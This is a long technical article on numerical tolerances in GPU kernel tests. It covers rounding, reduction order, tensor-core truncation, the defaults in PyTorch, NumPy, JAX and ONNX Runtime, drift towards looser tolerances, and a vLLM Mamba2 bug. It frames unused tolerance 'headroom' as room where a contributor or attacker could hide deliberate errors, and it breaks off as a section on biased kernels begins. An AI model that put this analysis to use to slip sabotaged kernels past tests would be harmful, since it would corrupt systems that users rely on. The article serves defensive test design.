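# Numerical tolerances in kernel tests and the deliberate errors they could hide

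## Floating-point rounding and why correct kernels disagree

Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic in a modern neural network. A kernel is a routine that runs on the GPU and computes one operation, or several fused into a single pass. Most programmers call kernels only indirectly, through a framework such as PyTorch. The framework provides operators, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and normalisation, that act on tensors, the multidimensional arrays holding a model's weights and intermediate values. One operator can have many kernels, each for a particular number format, tensor shape or chip, and engineers keep writing more because faster kernels make models cheaper to train and run.

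A kernel test usually runs the new kernel and a trusted computation, the reference, on the same inputs and compares the two outputs element by element. Two correct programs often give slightly different numbers because computers round, so the test passes any element whose difference from the reference is at most atol + rtol·|expected|, an absolute allowance plus a relative one. This matters for security because a contributor, an attacker with a compromised maintainer account, or a dependency could introduce a change whose error looks like rounding, and the test would pass it if the error stayed within the allowance.

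### Number formats, ulps and unit roundoff

A binary floating-point number works like scientific notation, with a sign, a significand with a fixed number of bits p, and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The exponent determines the format's range and the significand determines its precision. Kernels mix several formats. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes current practice as fp32 for running sums and row statistics, fp16 and bf16 for activations and weights, and the 8-bit FP8 formats for gradients and the inputs of matrix multiplications. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the significand lengths and ranges below. The lengths include the leading 1 of every normalised number, which the hardware does not store.

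| Format | Significand bits | Gap just above 1 | Unit roundoff u | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 2^-23 ≈ 1.2e-7 | 2^-24 ≈ 6.0e-8 | about 3.4e38 |
| fp16 | 11 | 2^-10 ≈ 9.8e-4 | 2^-11 ≈ 4.9e-4 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 2^-7 ≈ 7.8e-3 | 2^-8 ≈ 3.9e-3 | about 3.4e38 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 2^-3 = 0.125 | 2^-4 = 0.0625 | 448 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 3 | 2^-2 = 0.25 | 2^-3 = 0.125 | 57,344 |

Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but bf16 has the same exponent range as fp32 and three fewer bits of precision than fp16.

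The gap between neighbouring numbers at a given magnitude is the unit in the last place, or ulp. It stays constant from one power of two to the next and then doubles. In bf16 the neighbours of 1 lie 1/128 apart, but from 256 upwards the gap is 2, so the format has no way of writing 257. Rounding to nearest moves a value by at most half an ulp. In relative terms, rounding a real number z gives

fl(z) = z(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u = 2^-p,

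as long as z neither overflows nor falls into the thin region near zero where precision runs out. The constant u is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. As drisspg (2025) works out in a blog post on PyTorch's tolerances, a half-ulp error is about twice as large in relative terms just above a power of two as just below the next one. The bound u describes the bad end of that range.

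A typical normalisation kernel loads its inputs in bf16, converts them to fp32, does its sums there and stores the result in bf16. The final store can introduce a relative error of up to 0.4%, which is 65,536 times the unit roundoff of fp32. This rounding usually removes small disagreements between two kernels. Occasionally, though, their fp32 results fall on either side of the midpoint between two adjacent bf16 numbers. The outputs then differ by a whole bf16 ulp, between 0.4% and 0.8% of the value, even if the fp32 results agreed to six digits.

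### Why the order of addition matters

For real numbers, (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition breaks this rule, because the machine rounds after every step. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an essay of September 2025, has a three-number example in double precision:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is far smaller than half an ulp of 1e20, so the first addition rounds it away. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel before 0.1 is added.

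The order of the additions can matter even for moderate numbers. In fp16, the representable values just above 2048 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2048 gives 2049, which is halfway between two of them, and the standard tie rule rounds it back to 2048. Adding another 1 has the same result, so (2048 + 1) + 1 is 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) is 2050. Longer sums can produce many different results. Thinking Machines Lab took the eight numbers ±1e-10, ±1e-5, ±0.01 and ±1, whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and found 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

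### What changes the order on a GPU

A reduction combines many numbers into one, such as the sum inside a matrix product or the average of a row. The order in which it combines them depends on how the kernel's author divided the work among the GPU's cores, which is mostly chosen for speed.

The simplest way to compute a matrix product is to divide the output into tiles and have one core compute the full sum for every element in a tile. This works well with many tiles, but a 1,024 × 1,024 output divided into 128 × 128 tiles has only 64, too few to keep a large GPU busy. The usual solution is a split-K kernel (K is the length of the shared dimension), in which several cores each sum some of the terms for an element and a final step combines their partial sums. Attention kernels split their sums the same way along the stored sequence. With 1,000 stored positions, one kernel might use four stretches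 of 250 and another might use three of 256 and one of 232. Both compute the same mathematical sum, but they round at different points. Stream-K splits the sum differently for different output tiles, so even an element's position in the batch can affect its last bits.

Tile boundaries can shift without any such decision. Thinking Machines Lab describes an attention kernel with blocks of 32 that handles 80 cached positions and 48 new ones separately. This takes five blocks, three for the cached positions and two for the new ones, whereas all 128 positions handled together would fill four.

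Atomic additions are another way to combine partial sums. Each core adds its contribution directly to one shared memory location. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is added, but not in what order, so a kernel built this way can return different bits on two runs with identical inputs. Thinking Machines Lab argues convincingly that atomic additions seldom cause irreproducible language-model output, though people often blame them for it. The forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic additions, and when the lab repeated a bf16 matrix product 1,000 times, it got the same bits every time. Atomic additions remain mainly in a few operations where avoiding them would hurt performance, such as scattered additions and the backward pass of FlashAttention, a widely used attention algorithm.

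Batch size matters more in practice. A library may choose different tile sizes or splits for large and small batches, so the result for one row of a matrix can depend on how many other rows are in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) traces most of the variation in served models to this effect, since a server groups each user's request with whatever else has arrived. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied a single row by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The largest difference between the two results was 1,669.25, which is well within ordinary rounding error by the bounds below. In another experiment, the lab asked a 235-billion-parameter model the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 distinct answers that were identical for the first 102 tokens.

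Results can also depend on the hardware. Matrix products on recent NVIDIA GPUs run on tensor cores, special units that multiply small matrices in one instruction. For fp16 and bf16 inputs, Khattak and Mikaitis found that the V100 adds four products at a time, the A100 eight, and the H100 and B200 sixteen. A sum of 4,096 products therefore takes 1,024, 512 or 256 steps, depending on the chip. The accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, also varies in width. It keeps 23 bits after the binary point on the V100, 24 on the A100, and 25 on the H100 and B200. For FP8 inputs the change is larger, from 13 bits on the H100 to 25 on the B200. Even a single H100 can give two answers for the same FP8 inputs, because it has an older instruction that converts them to fp16 and uses the fp16 hardware, and a newer one that works on FP8 natively with the 13-bit accumulator.

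*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that these differences can significantly alter a model's responses when the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version changes. The effect is especially strong in reasoning models, where a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the text.

### Why a test cannot simply demand equal bits

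If a test required a new matrix-multiplication kernel to match the reference bit for bit, even a correct kernel would usually fail because its tiling differed from the reference's. A failure therefore wouldn't show whether the kernel was correct.

No standard specifies which order is correct. IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, fully determines the result of a single addition but not of a reduction. Fasi, Higham and colleagues (2021) point out in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* that it does not prescribe the order of the partial sums and that it permits a wider internal format. NVIDIA's documentation does not specify the accumulation order or rounding of tensor cores. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) conclude in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* that, for matrix units in general, software settings cannot make the results match across devices.

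Shi defines correctness in a way that allows this freedom. A specification consists of a reference program and a precision plan, which lists the format of each stored value and each accumulator. The plan leaves open the order and tree shape of every sum, the division into tiles, and the use of fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. Any kernel that follows the plan counts as correct, whichever of these choices it makes. A split-K kernel that stores its partial sums in low precision departs from the plan by adding extra roundings, and its errors can be much larger than those caused by reordering.

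Shi says that the freedom to choose the order of addition "makes bit-exact testing impossible", which is a fair description for two kernels that different people wrote for speed. It is slightly too strong in general, because a team that controls both kernels can make them use the same order, and because order has no effect when every partial sum is exact, as with small integers.

Correct kernels can also disagree for reasons other than the order of operations. GPU kernels often use approximate versions of elementary functions. Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python, computes the fp32 exponential using a hardware approximation to powers of two, and its default fp32 division can err by more than half an ulp. Other differences come from deliberate design choices. Liger-Kernel, an open-source kernel library, lets users apply the weights of RMSNorm (a layer that divides each row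 by its root mean square) in either bf16 or fp32, and both versions are correct even though they produce different numbers.

### How large the error can get

Most of the sums that matter here are inner products, s = Σ x_i y_i with n terms. Each element of a matrix product is one, and a plain sum is the case where every y_i equals 1. Each operation in the computation multiplies its exact result by some factor 1 + δ with |δ| ≤ u. A term x_i y_i picks up one such factor when the kernel forms the product and at most n − 1 more as the sum passes through the additions. The computed result is therefore

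ŝ = Σ x_i y_i (1 + ψ_i),

where each 1 + ψ_i is a product of at most n factors close to 1. If nu < 1, the classical analysis gives |ψ_i| ≤ γ_n = nu/(1 − nu), and so

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ_n Σ|x_i y_i| ≈ n·u·Σ|x_i y_i|.

This bound holds for every order of addition, so a test can use it even when the kernel's order is unknown. It is also much larger than the typical error, because reaching it would require every rounding to be as large as possible and to shift the result in the same direction.

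Numerical analysts have long used a rule of thumb that takes the square root of the constant, on the grounds that errors of both signs mostly cancel. Higham and Mary (2019), in *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, gave the rule a rigorous basis. They assume that the δ are independent random variables with mean zero, and they assume nothing further about their distribution. Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, and Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded independent variables is likely to stray from its mean, does the rest. The constant γ_n gives way to

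γ̃_n(λ) = exp(λ√n·u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1 ≈ λ√n·u,

where λ is a safety factor that the user chooses. For any one term the new bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). An inner product needs it to hold for all n terms at once, so the allowed probability of failure grows by a factor of n.

For an inner product of length n = 4,096 in fp32, the worst-case bound is 4,096 × 2^-24, about 2.4e-4, and the probabilistic bound with λ = 1 is 64 × 2^-24, about 3.8e-6. Both figures are relative to Σ|x_i y_i|, and they differ by a factor of 64. The theorem gives no guarantee at λ = 1 for a sum this long. At λ = 6 the bound holds with probability above 99.98% and rises to 2.3e-5, still about a tenth of the worst case. Even so, when Higham and Mary ran 5,000 single-precision inner products on random entries between 0 and 1, the λ = 1 bound failed only once, narrowly. On entries between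 −1 and 1 it never failed, and the actual error grew more slowly than √n. Higham and Mary later proved, in *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, that data with zero or small mean allow a tighter bound.

The same arithmetic explains why kernels keep their running sums in fp32. With a bf16 accumulator and n = 4,096, n·u would be 16 and the worst-case theorem would not apply. Even √n·u would be 0.25, a possible error of a quarter of Σ|x_i y_i|. In fp16, Higham and Mary found that the worst-case bound cannot guarantee any correct digits beyond about a thousand terms, although the actual error was only around 0.01. Their experiments added terms one after another. Kernels that add in a tree, or use extra precision inside each block, can have much smaller errors than either formula gives.

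The assumption that rounding errors have zero mean can fail in correct code. Rounding is deterministic, and a fixed input produces the same errors every time, so the randomness is part of the model, not the GPU's behavior. Higham and Mary say that their model is not always realistic. Later analyses dropped part of it. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives one roundoff bound that assumes independent errors and one that does not, but both still assume zero mean.

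Higham and Mary show one such failure with very long sums of nonnegative numbers. As the running total grows, its ulp grows too, until many of the new terms are smaller than half an ulp and adding them leaves the total unchanged. Each lost term makes the total too small. In fp32 this began at around a million terms, and from there the error grew faster than the √n bound for every value of λ. In half precision it begins at about 10,000 terms, and sums in real models can be that long.

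Rounding errors are not independent when the inputs are constant. If every term of the sum is the same number, each addition makes the same rounding error while the running total stays between two consecutive powers of two. The accumulated error grows steadily until the total crosses the next power of two, where the direction of the error may change. This happens with a tensor of identical values but not with random test data.

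### Cancellation

All of these bounds measure the error against Σ|x_i y_i|, the total size of the terms. A user of the result more naturally measures it against the result itself. Dividing by |s| gives

|ŝ − s| / |s| ≤ γ̃_n(λ) · Σ|x_i y_i| / |Σ x_i y_i|.

The last factor equals 1 when all the terms have the same sign. When positive and negative terms nearly cancel, it can be arbitrarily large, and so can the relative error.

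Suppose a kernel sums 4,096 terms whose magnitudes vary slightly around 1, so that Σ|x_i y_i| is about 4,096 and the partial sums need rounding. The probabilistic bound with λ = 1 allows an absolute error of about 0.016 in fp32. If the terms all have the same sign and add up to about 4,096, that is a relative error of 3.8e-6. If they cancel down to 64, it is 2.4e-4. If they cancel down to 0.01, the error may exceed the answer, and the computed sum may have the wrong sign. A correct kernel can produce any of these errors, because rounding the partial sums loses information before the last addition.

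The difference of 1,669.25 between two batch sizes is an example. The matrices in that experiment held evenly spaced values between −1,000 and 1,000. In each output element, the magnitudes of the 4,096 products add up to about 2 billion, but the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so no result is larger than about 1.7 million. Relative to the results, the difference is at least one part in a thousand, which is thousands of times the unit roundoff of fp32. Relative to the 2 billion, it is 8e-7, roughly a fifth of √n·u. The difference would look like a fault to someone who saw only the outputs, but it is consistent with rounding given the inputs.

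### Accumulators that truncate

The probabilistic bound assumes that a machine rounds to nearest, but many tensor cores do not. Fasi and colleagues tested the V100, T4 and A100 with inputs whose results depend on the rounding rule, and found that their tensor cores round toward zero when they add. Khattak and Mikaitis later confirmed this for sums that tensor cores return in fp32, on chips from the V100 of 2017 to the B200, with fp16 and bf16 inputs and, on the chips that support it, FP8.

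The tensor core computes a block of products exactly. It then shifts the products and the running sum to align their binary points with that of the largest value among them. It drops any bits that the shift pushes past the end of the accumulator, adds what remains, and truncates again when it converts the total to fp32. Truncating avoids the circuitry that proper rounding would need after every addition.

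Truncation can also make a sum depend on how its products are factored. On the V100, Khattak and Mikaitis added two products, each equal to 2^-23, to a third equal to 2.25. When they formed 2.25 as 1.5 × 1.5, the result was 2.25 + 2^-22. When they formed it as 1 × 2.25, the result was exactly 2.25, because the hardware holds this version of 2.25 with a different exponent and cuts off the small terms.

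For a test, the direction of the error matters most. Rounding to nearest produces errors between minus half an ulp and plus half an ulp, which average out. Truncation loses between zero and one ulp, half an ulp on average, and always toward zero. An A100 needs 512 steps to sum 4,096 products. Its accumulator holds one bit more than fp32, so the final truncation in each step drops either nothing or half an ulp. If the two cases are equally common, and the running sum is positive and stays between the same two powers of two, that truncation alone loses about 128 ulps over the 512 steps. Bits lost in aligning the products add to this error. Rounding the exact total of each step to nearest would typically leave an error of six or seven ulps, of either sign. The 128 ulps are a relative error of at most 1.5e-5. Storing the result in bf16, whose rounding error can be 256 times as large, would hide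 most of that, but an fp32 output would show it.

Since these errors need not cancel, Shi uses a worst-case bound for truncating accumulators instead of the √n bound. For K products that the hardware adds in blocks of b, the bound is (K + 2⌈K/b⌉)·2u times the sum of the magnitudes, plus a small term for underflow. With K = 4,096 and b = 16, the multiplier is about 5.5e-4, more than twice the classical worst case for rounding to nearest. Shi's measurements give some support for this choice, since Triton's matrix-multiplication primitive showed a bias toward zero on both GPUs in the study, an A100 and an RTX PRO 6000.

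Khattak and colleagues found that the matrix units of AMD's MI100 add each small block of fp16 products without intermediate loss and then round to nearest. The same high-level code can therefore produce results biased toward zero on an A100 but errors of both signs on an MI100.

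## How a kernel test decides and how its tolerances are set

A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to a few of many small networks, the experts, and adds up their weighted outputs. Hugging Face's *test moe*, a test file in a kernel package on that company's model-sharing site, checks a fast Triton kernel for such a layer. The test starts with activations for a batch of tokens, two tensors of expert weights, and scores that decide which experts each token goes to. It runs a plain PyTorch implementation, the reference, on these inputs. In some configurations it then pads the weights with extra columns and slices them off again, so that the kernel reads the same numbers from a different memory layout. Finally, it runs the kernel and compares the two outputs using PyTorch's assert_close, with atol = 0.02 and rtol = 0.

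The test passes if no element differs from the reference by more than 0.02. How strict that is depends on the size of the outputs. For an expected value of 5, the tolerance is 0.4%, about the error from one bf16 rounding. For an expected value of 0.02, the kernel could return 0 or 0.04 and still pass.

The documentation of PyTorch's *torch.testing* module defines the comparison. Both tensors must have the same shape, number format and device, and every element must satisfy

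|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol·|expected|.

An infinity passes only if the expected value is the same infinity. A NaN, which marks an undefined result, fails by default even if the expected value is also NaN. The relative part of the tolerance depends on the expected value, so a kernel that returns larger numbers does not get a larger allowance.

One element outside the allowance fails the whole test, even if millions of others match. The error message then gives the number of mismatched elements and the largest absolute and relative differences. A passing test prints nothing, so a developer cannot tell whether the kernel's errors reached 5% of the allowance or 95%.

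Most tests draw their inputs at random. PyTorch's helper make_tensor, for example, fills a floating-point tensor with values drawn uniformly between −9 and 9. KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels written by language models, tests each kernel on only five random inputs, according to Shi.

### PyTorch's defaults in ulps

When a developer gives assert_close no tolerances, it uses defaults that depend on the number format. The table lists these defaults, the number of ulps that rtol covers, and the magnitude of the expected value at which the two parts of the allowance are equal.

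| Format | rtol | atol | rtol in ulps | atol/rtol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 1e-7 | 1e-7 | 450–900 million | 1 |
| fp32 | 1.3e-6 | 1e-5 | 11–22 | 7.7 |
| fp16 | 1e-3 | 1e-5 | 1.0–2.0 | 0.01 |
| bf16 | 1.6e-2 | 1e-5 | 2.0–4.1 | 0.0006 |

The ulp column gives ranges because the size of an ulp relative to the value varies by a factor of two. Stored values between consecutive powers of two differ by a whole number of ulps, so for outputs of ordinary size the defaults accept a difference of two to four ulps in bf16 and one or two in fp16.

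The fp16 setting is tight. For values just above 1, the final store can make two correct kernels differ by one ulp, which uses 97% of the allowance.

A correct kernel can fail the fp32 default tolerance on a long sum, even though that default looks looser. For the sum of 4,096 terms that cancel down to 64, the default allows an error of 9.3e-5, while the probabilistic bound on the error is 0.016, about 170 times as large.

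FP8 is not in PyTorch's list, so it falls under "other", where both tolerances are zero. A developer who compares FP8 outputs directly must either choose a tolerance or demand equality. When the two tensors have different formats and the developer has turned off the format check, assert_close uses the larger of the two formats' tolerances. An fp32 output compared with a bf16 reference therefore gets the bf16 tolerance.

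### Where atol takes over from rtol

Above the magnitude atol/rtol, most of the allowance comes from rtol. Below it, most comes from atol, which does not shrink with the expected value. The permitted relative error is atol/|expected| + rtol, and it grows quickly for small outputs:

| Expected magnitude | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00014% | 0.10% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.0011% | 0.10% | 1.6% |
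| 0.01 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 100% | 102% |

An fp32 output of 0.001 can therefore be wrong by 1%, or about 86,000 ulps, and still pass. The fp32 format resolves values 8,192 times more finely than fp16, but the default tolerances for the two formats permit almost the same error at this size. If the correct output is 0.00001 or smaller, a kernel can return zero and pass.

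In fp32, atol contributes more to the allowance than rtol when the expected value is below 7.7 in magnitude, which covers most comparisons in practice. If an operator's outputs are spread evenly between −9 and 9, as make_tensor's inputs are, about 85% of them fall below that magnitude. A normalisation layer typically produces values around 1, where the full allowance is about 95 ulps and rtol contributes only 11 of them.

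Softmax turns a row of scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so over a vocabulary of 32,000 words the average probability is about 0.00003. The default fp32 tolerance would allow an error of 32% in a value of that size.

A low rate of false alarms can hide this weakness. Shi ran correct kernels on inputs close to the smallest numbers their formats can hold, and only 0.2% of the runs wrongly failed under the libraries' own tolerances. On three other kinds of unusual input, the failure rate under the same tolerances was between 20% and 39%. The tiny inputs caused few failures because atol was far larger than the outputs. Shi points out that a fixed atol then misses relative errors of any size.

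### The defaults in NumPy, ONNX Runtime and JAX

Tests need some absolute tolerance because a purely relative one vanishes when the expected value is zero. NumPy, the standard array library for Python, uses the same formula in its assert_allclose function but by default sets atol to 0 and rtol to 1e-7, so if the expected value is zero, only zero passes. NumPy's documentation gives the example of the sine of multiples of π. The exact answers are zero, the computed ones are around 1e-16, and the example passes only because it sets atol to 1e-15. NumPy's default rtol is also smaller than one fp32 ulp just above 1, so tests of low-precision kernels have to override it. Unlike PyTorch, NumPy accepts two NaNs in the same position by default.

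ONNX Runtime, an engine for running trained models, switched its tests to the combined formula about two years ago after a failure of this kind, in a change called *Update tolerance of provider tests to fix flaky tests*. In one matrix-multiplication test, the expected value was −1.3e-6 and the kernel returned 0, but the relative tolerance allowed a difference of only 2.6e-8. An fp32 atol of 1e-5 fixed that case. The developers set atol to 0.0025 for fp16 and 0.02 for bf16, which are 250 and 2,000 times PyTorch's defaults.

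JAX, Google's array library for machine learning, has a default tolerance for each number format, which individual tests can override. Its early test utilities (Google, 2018) used 1e-6 for fp32, 1e-3 for fp16 and 1e-2 for bf16. OpenSecura's *run tf2xla serialization tests*, a newer script for testing JAX operators, uses the same three values and adds 0.1 for FP8.

| Library | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
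|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | rtol 1.3e-6, atol 1e-5 | rtol 1e-3, atol 1e-5 | rtol 1.6e-2, atol 1e-5 |
| ONNX Runtime | rtol 1e-4, atol 1e-5 | rtol 1e-3, atol 2.5e-3 | rtol 1e-2, atol 2e-2 |
| JAX | 1e-6 | 1e-3 | 1e-2 |
| NumPy | rtol 1e-7, atol 0 | rtol 1e-7, atol 0 | no separate default |

The rtol values for the 16-bit formats are similar in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, but the difference in atol can matter far more. For an expected bf16 output of 0.01, PyTorch accepts results from 0.0098 to 0.0102, while ONNX Runtime accepts results from −0.010 to 0.030, including some with the wrong sign.

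### How developers choose the values

PyTorch's documentation lists its default tolerances without deriving them. The default rtol is about 2 times the unit roundoff for fp16, 4 times for bf16 and 22 times for fp32, and no obvious rule connects the three multiples. JAX's per-format defaults date from a change made about six years ago, *Change test tolerance logic not to choose tolerance values based on flags*. The developers' description of that change includes the line "Fix up a number of tolerances to make tests pass."

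Projects also copy tolerances from one another. One kernel package on Hugging Face takes its values from a PyTorch test file and links to the exact line. Its atol for fp16 and bf16 is 1e-3, a hundred times the assert_close default.

Other tolerances are set from experience. AWS Neuron's *Module-Level Accuracy Test Guidelines*, written for Amazon's AI chips, advise engineers to set thresholds with "domain expertise" and use 1% for attention. They also warn that the error in attention grows exponentially with the range of the weights, so a threshold that suits one range may not suit another. In the PyTorch forum thread *fp8 acceptable accuracy threshold*, a user asked why an FP8 test had an rtol of 0.05 and an atol of 0.07. A later post said, after an internal discussion, that 0.05 was normal.

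*An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that up to 25% of the assertions in deep-learning libraries accept approximate results.

AMD's kernel library aiter is considering a formula instead. Its mixture-of-experts tests had a fixed atol of 100, and a proposal that Shi describes would replace it with

rtol = f · max(u_c, u_o, K·u_acc)
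atol = f · 2^⌊log₂ max|r|⌋ · max(u_c, 2u_o, K·u_acc).

Here u_c, u_o and u_acc are the unit roundoffs of the compute, output and accumulator formats, K is the length of the sum, r is the reference output and f is a safety factor. For a bf16 kernel with an fp32 accumulator, K = 4,096, f = 1 and a largest output of 10, rtol is 0.0039 and atol is 0.0625. That atol is 1,600 times smaller than the old one and equals one bf16 ulp of the largest output.

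This is a clear improvement on 100, but every element in the tensor still gets the same atol, however small the element is. The formula also ignores cancellation and the way errors build up over several operations. With f = 1, it failed 97% of correct vLLM runs in Shi's experiments, and 54 of 80 correct fp32 runs of one Liger kernel. A larger f would reduce the false alarms but let more faults through.

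### Flaky tests and the drift towards looser tolerances

A flaky test sometimes fails although nobody has broken the code. In kernel tests, the cause can be a new random seed, atomic additions that ran in a different order, or a new GPU or compiler. The failure blocks other people's work, and the quickest fix is often to loosen the tolerance. A tolerance that is too loose causes no failures, so nobody has a reason to review it.

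In a typical case from Red Hat's issue tracker, one of PyTorch's own tests failed on a CPU because 9 of 36 elements were outside the default fp32 tolerances, with a largest absolute difference of 3.0e-5. In another Red Hat report, engineers attributed 43 failed tests to a tolerance of 0.01 that was too strict for INT4, a 4-bit integer format. Reports like these are often right, since a tolerance below the ordinary error of a correct kernel is a mistake. But a developer who sees only a failed comparison cannot easily tell that mistake from a small fault in the kernel.

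Shi searched the full histories, up to 1 October 2026, of 11 open-source kernel libraries, including FlashAttention, vLLM, Liger-Kernel and NVIDIA's TransformerEngine. An automated detector found 247 commits that seemed to change a tolerance or similarity threshold in test code. It classed 125 as loosening a threshold and 70 as tightening one, with 13 in both groups. The other 65 only replaced a number with a formula.

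Shi checked the detector by comparing a random sample of 40 loosening reports and 40 tightening reports with the actual code changes. OpenAI's Codex made the initial judgments, and an author reviewed all 80. The tolerance had really changed in 35 of the loosening reports and 25 of the tightening ones. After correction for these error rates, there were about 2.5 loosenings for every tightening. This ratio counts commits, regardless of how large each change was or whether it was justified.

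Shi also found that in the current tests, 178 of the 397 bf16 rtol values written as plain numbers (45%) are at or above PyTorch's default of 0.016. The other 55% are stricter than the default.

Some tolerances are extreme. Liger-Kernel's bf16 test of a SwiGLU layer, a gated feed-forward layer, has an atol of 10,000, so a kernel could replace every output smaller than 10,000 in magnitude with zero and pass. A large atol may be reasonable if the outputs are large enough, and the two correct matrix products that Thinking Machines Lab compared differed by 1,669.

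### The Mamba2 offset bug in vLLM

vLLM, a widely used library for serving language models, had a very loose test for a kernel that contained a real bug. The kernel belongs to Mamba2, a type of layer that carries a running state along the sequence where a transformer would use attention. vLLM joins the sequences of several users end to end and cuts the result into chunks of fixed length, so a new sequence can begin in the middle of a chunk. If that sequence already had a state from earlier processing, and the chunk was longer than one of the kernel's tiles, the kernel used a wrong memory offset and corrupted the output.

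For most chunk sizes, the test set both atol and rtol to 0.5. With those tolerances, the test accepts any output from 0 to 2 when the expected value is 1, and a kernel can pass while returning zero wherever the expected value has a magnitude of 1 or less. For comparison, a test of a related kernel in the Mamba package on Hugging Face uses an rtol of 0.01 and an atol of 0.003.

The vLLM test also compared only one head and one channel of the output, and it never ran the joined sequences in bf16. When the developers merged a fix in August 2025, they improved the test and set its tolerances between 0.005 and 0.01, depending on sequence length.

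The missing comparisons probably did at least as much as the tolerance to hide the bug. On the inputs in Shi's replay of the bug, the old test's own tolerance caught the faulty kernel in 75 of 80 runs. A uniform tolerance of 0.01 caught it in 75 of 120 runs, a set that also includes bf16. Shi's checker, which computes an error bound for each input, caught it in all 120.

A second fault in the same code remained after the fix. When a sequence started inside one chunk and continued into the next, the kernel applied the wrong decay to its initial state. The developers corrected this in September 2025. In 90 replayed runs, a test with a tolerance of 0.01 caught the fault 51 times but also failed the corrected kernel 35 times. For this kernel, a single fixed tolerance was too loose for some inputs and too strict for others.

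### Headroom

Headroom is the part of a tolerance left over after ordinary error, where a deliberate error could hide. It depends on the input as well as the tolerance, because a correct kernel's ordinary error changes with the data.

Shi measured this for the backward pass of RMSNorm in bf16, which computes the gradients for training. Shi emulated correct kernels with different reduction orders on a CPU, using 20 random seeds and four tensor shapes for each kind of input, and then looked for the smallest value that, used for both atol and rtol, would pass every run against PyTorch's own bf16 result. That value was 0.00625 for Gaussian inputs and 0.125, twenty times as large, for near-degenerate rows.

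In a near-degenerate row, the mean square is close to ε, the small constant that keeps RMSNorm from dividing by zero. The kernel therefore divides by a very small number, which magnifies every rounding error.

A developer can therefore set the tolerance to 0.125 and avoid false alarms on both kinds of input. On Gaussian inputs, correct kernels then need only a twentieth of the tolerance, and the rest is headroom. A tolerance of 0.00625 removes the Gaussian headroom but makes correct kernels fail on near-degenerate rows. Many developers never see this choice because their tests contain only Gaussian inputs. An attacker would benefit most from a tolerance widened for difficult inputs and then applied to easy ones.

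Even on a single kind of input, the tolerance is looser than most elements need. The test fails if any element's error exceeds the tolerance, so it has to cover the largest error among perhaps millions of outputs. Two correct bf16 kernels may agree exactly on nearly all outputs and differ by one ulp on a few, but the tolerance allows every element the same two to four ulps.

### References that are less accurate than the kernel

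The reference program that computes the expected value also makes rounding errors. Most kernel tests run the reference in the same format as the kernel, and in bf16 or fp16 this often makes the reference less accurate than the kernel. A fused kernel typically rounds to bf16 only at the final store, while a reference that chains several PyTorch operators can round after each one. Cancellation in a later step can then make the errors from those extra roundings large relative to the result.

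Shi gives an example from the input gradient of RMSNorm. A float64 computation puts one element at about 0.00146491. Liger's kernel returns 0.00146484, an error of 0.005%, while the bf16 PyTorch reference gives 0.0018158, which is 24% too high. The default allowance around the reference value is 0.000039. The kernel's result differs from the reference by nine times that amount, so the test fails the kernel even though it is more accurate than the reference.

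Under PyTorch's default tolerances, correct Liger kernels failed 404 of 1,680 runs (24%) in Shi's main experiment, and correct vLLM kernels failed all 480. RMSNorm and rotary embeddings, a method for encoding word positions, failed every run in both bf16 and fp16, and those four configurations account for 320 of the 404 Liger failures. The other 17 configurations failed about 6% of their runs overall. A developer who tested one of the four with the default settings would have to change the tolerance or the reference to make it pass.

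In this situation, a wider tolerance must cover the reference's error as well as the kernel's, and a kernel more accurate than its reference leaves much of that tolerance unused. Liger's own tolerances, for the formats its tests cover, reduced false alarms on its kernels to 4.5%. vLLM's tolerances still failed 31% of correct runs.

A more precise reference avoids part of this problem. AWS Neuron's guidelines recommend comparing with an fp32 reference instead of a bf16 one, and Shi uses float64. This requires extra computation, but the difference then measures the kernel's own error much better. It does not solve the problem of varying inputs. Tolerances that Shi set from Gaussian inputs of a single shape wrongly failed 19.9% of Liger runs against the PyTorch reference and 18.0% against float64.

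Some developers want to match the less accurate program anyway, because users expect a new kernel to reproduce the outputs of the code it replaces. Liger's kernel for GEGLU, another gated layer, was more accurate than the Hugging Face version it was based on. In December 2025 the developers merged a change that copied one of that version's intermediate roundings into the kernel.

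## Small errors on every input: systematic bias and changed rounding

A kernel can use up the headroom in a tolerance by being slightly wrong on every element. The error needs no trigger and appears in every test run, but the kernel passes as long as the error stays within the tolerance. The calculations below use PyTorch's default tolerances and a float64 reference.

### Offsets, scale errors and truncating stores

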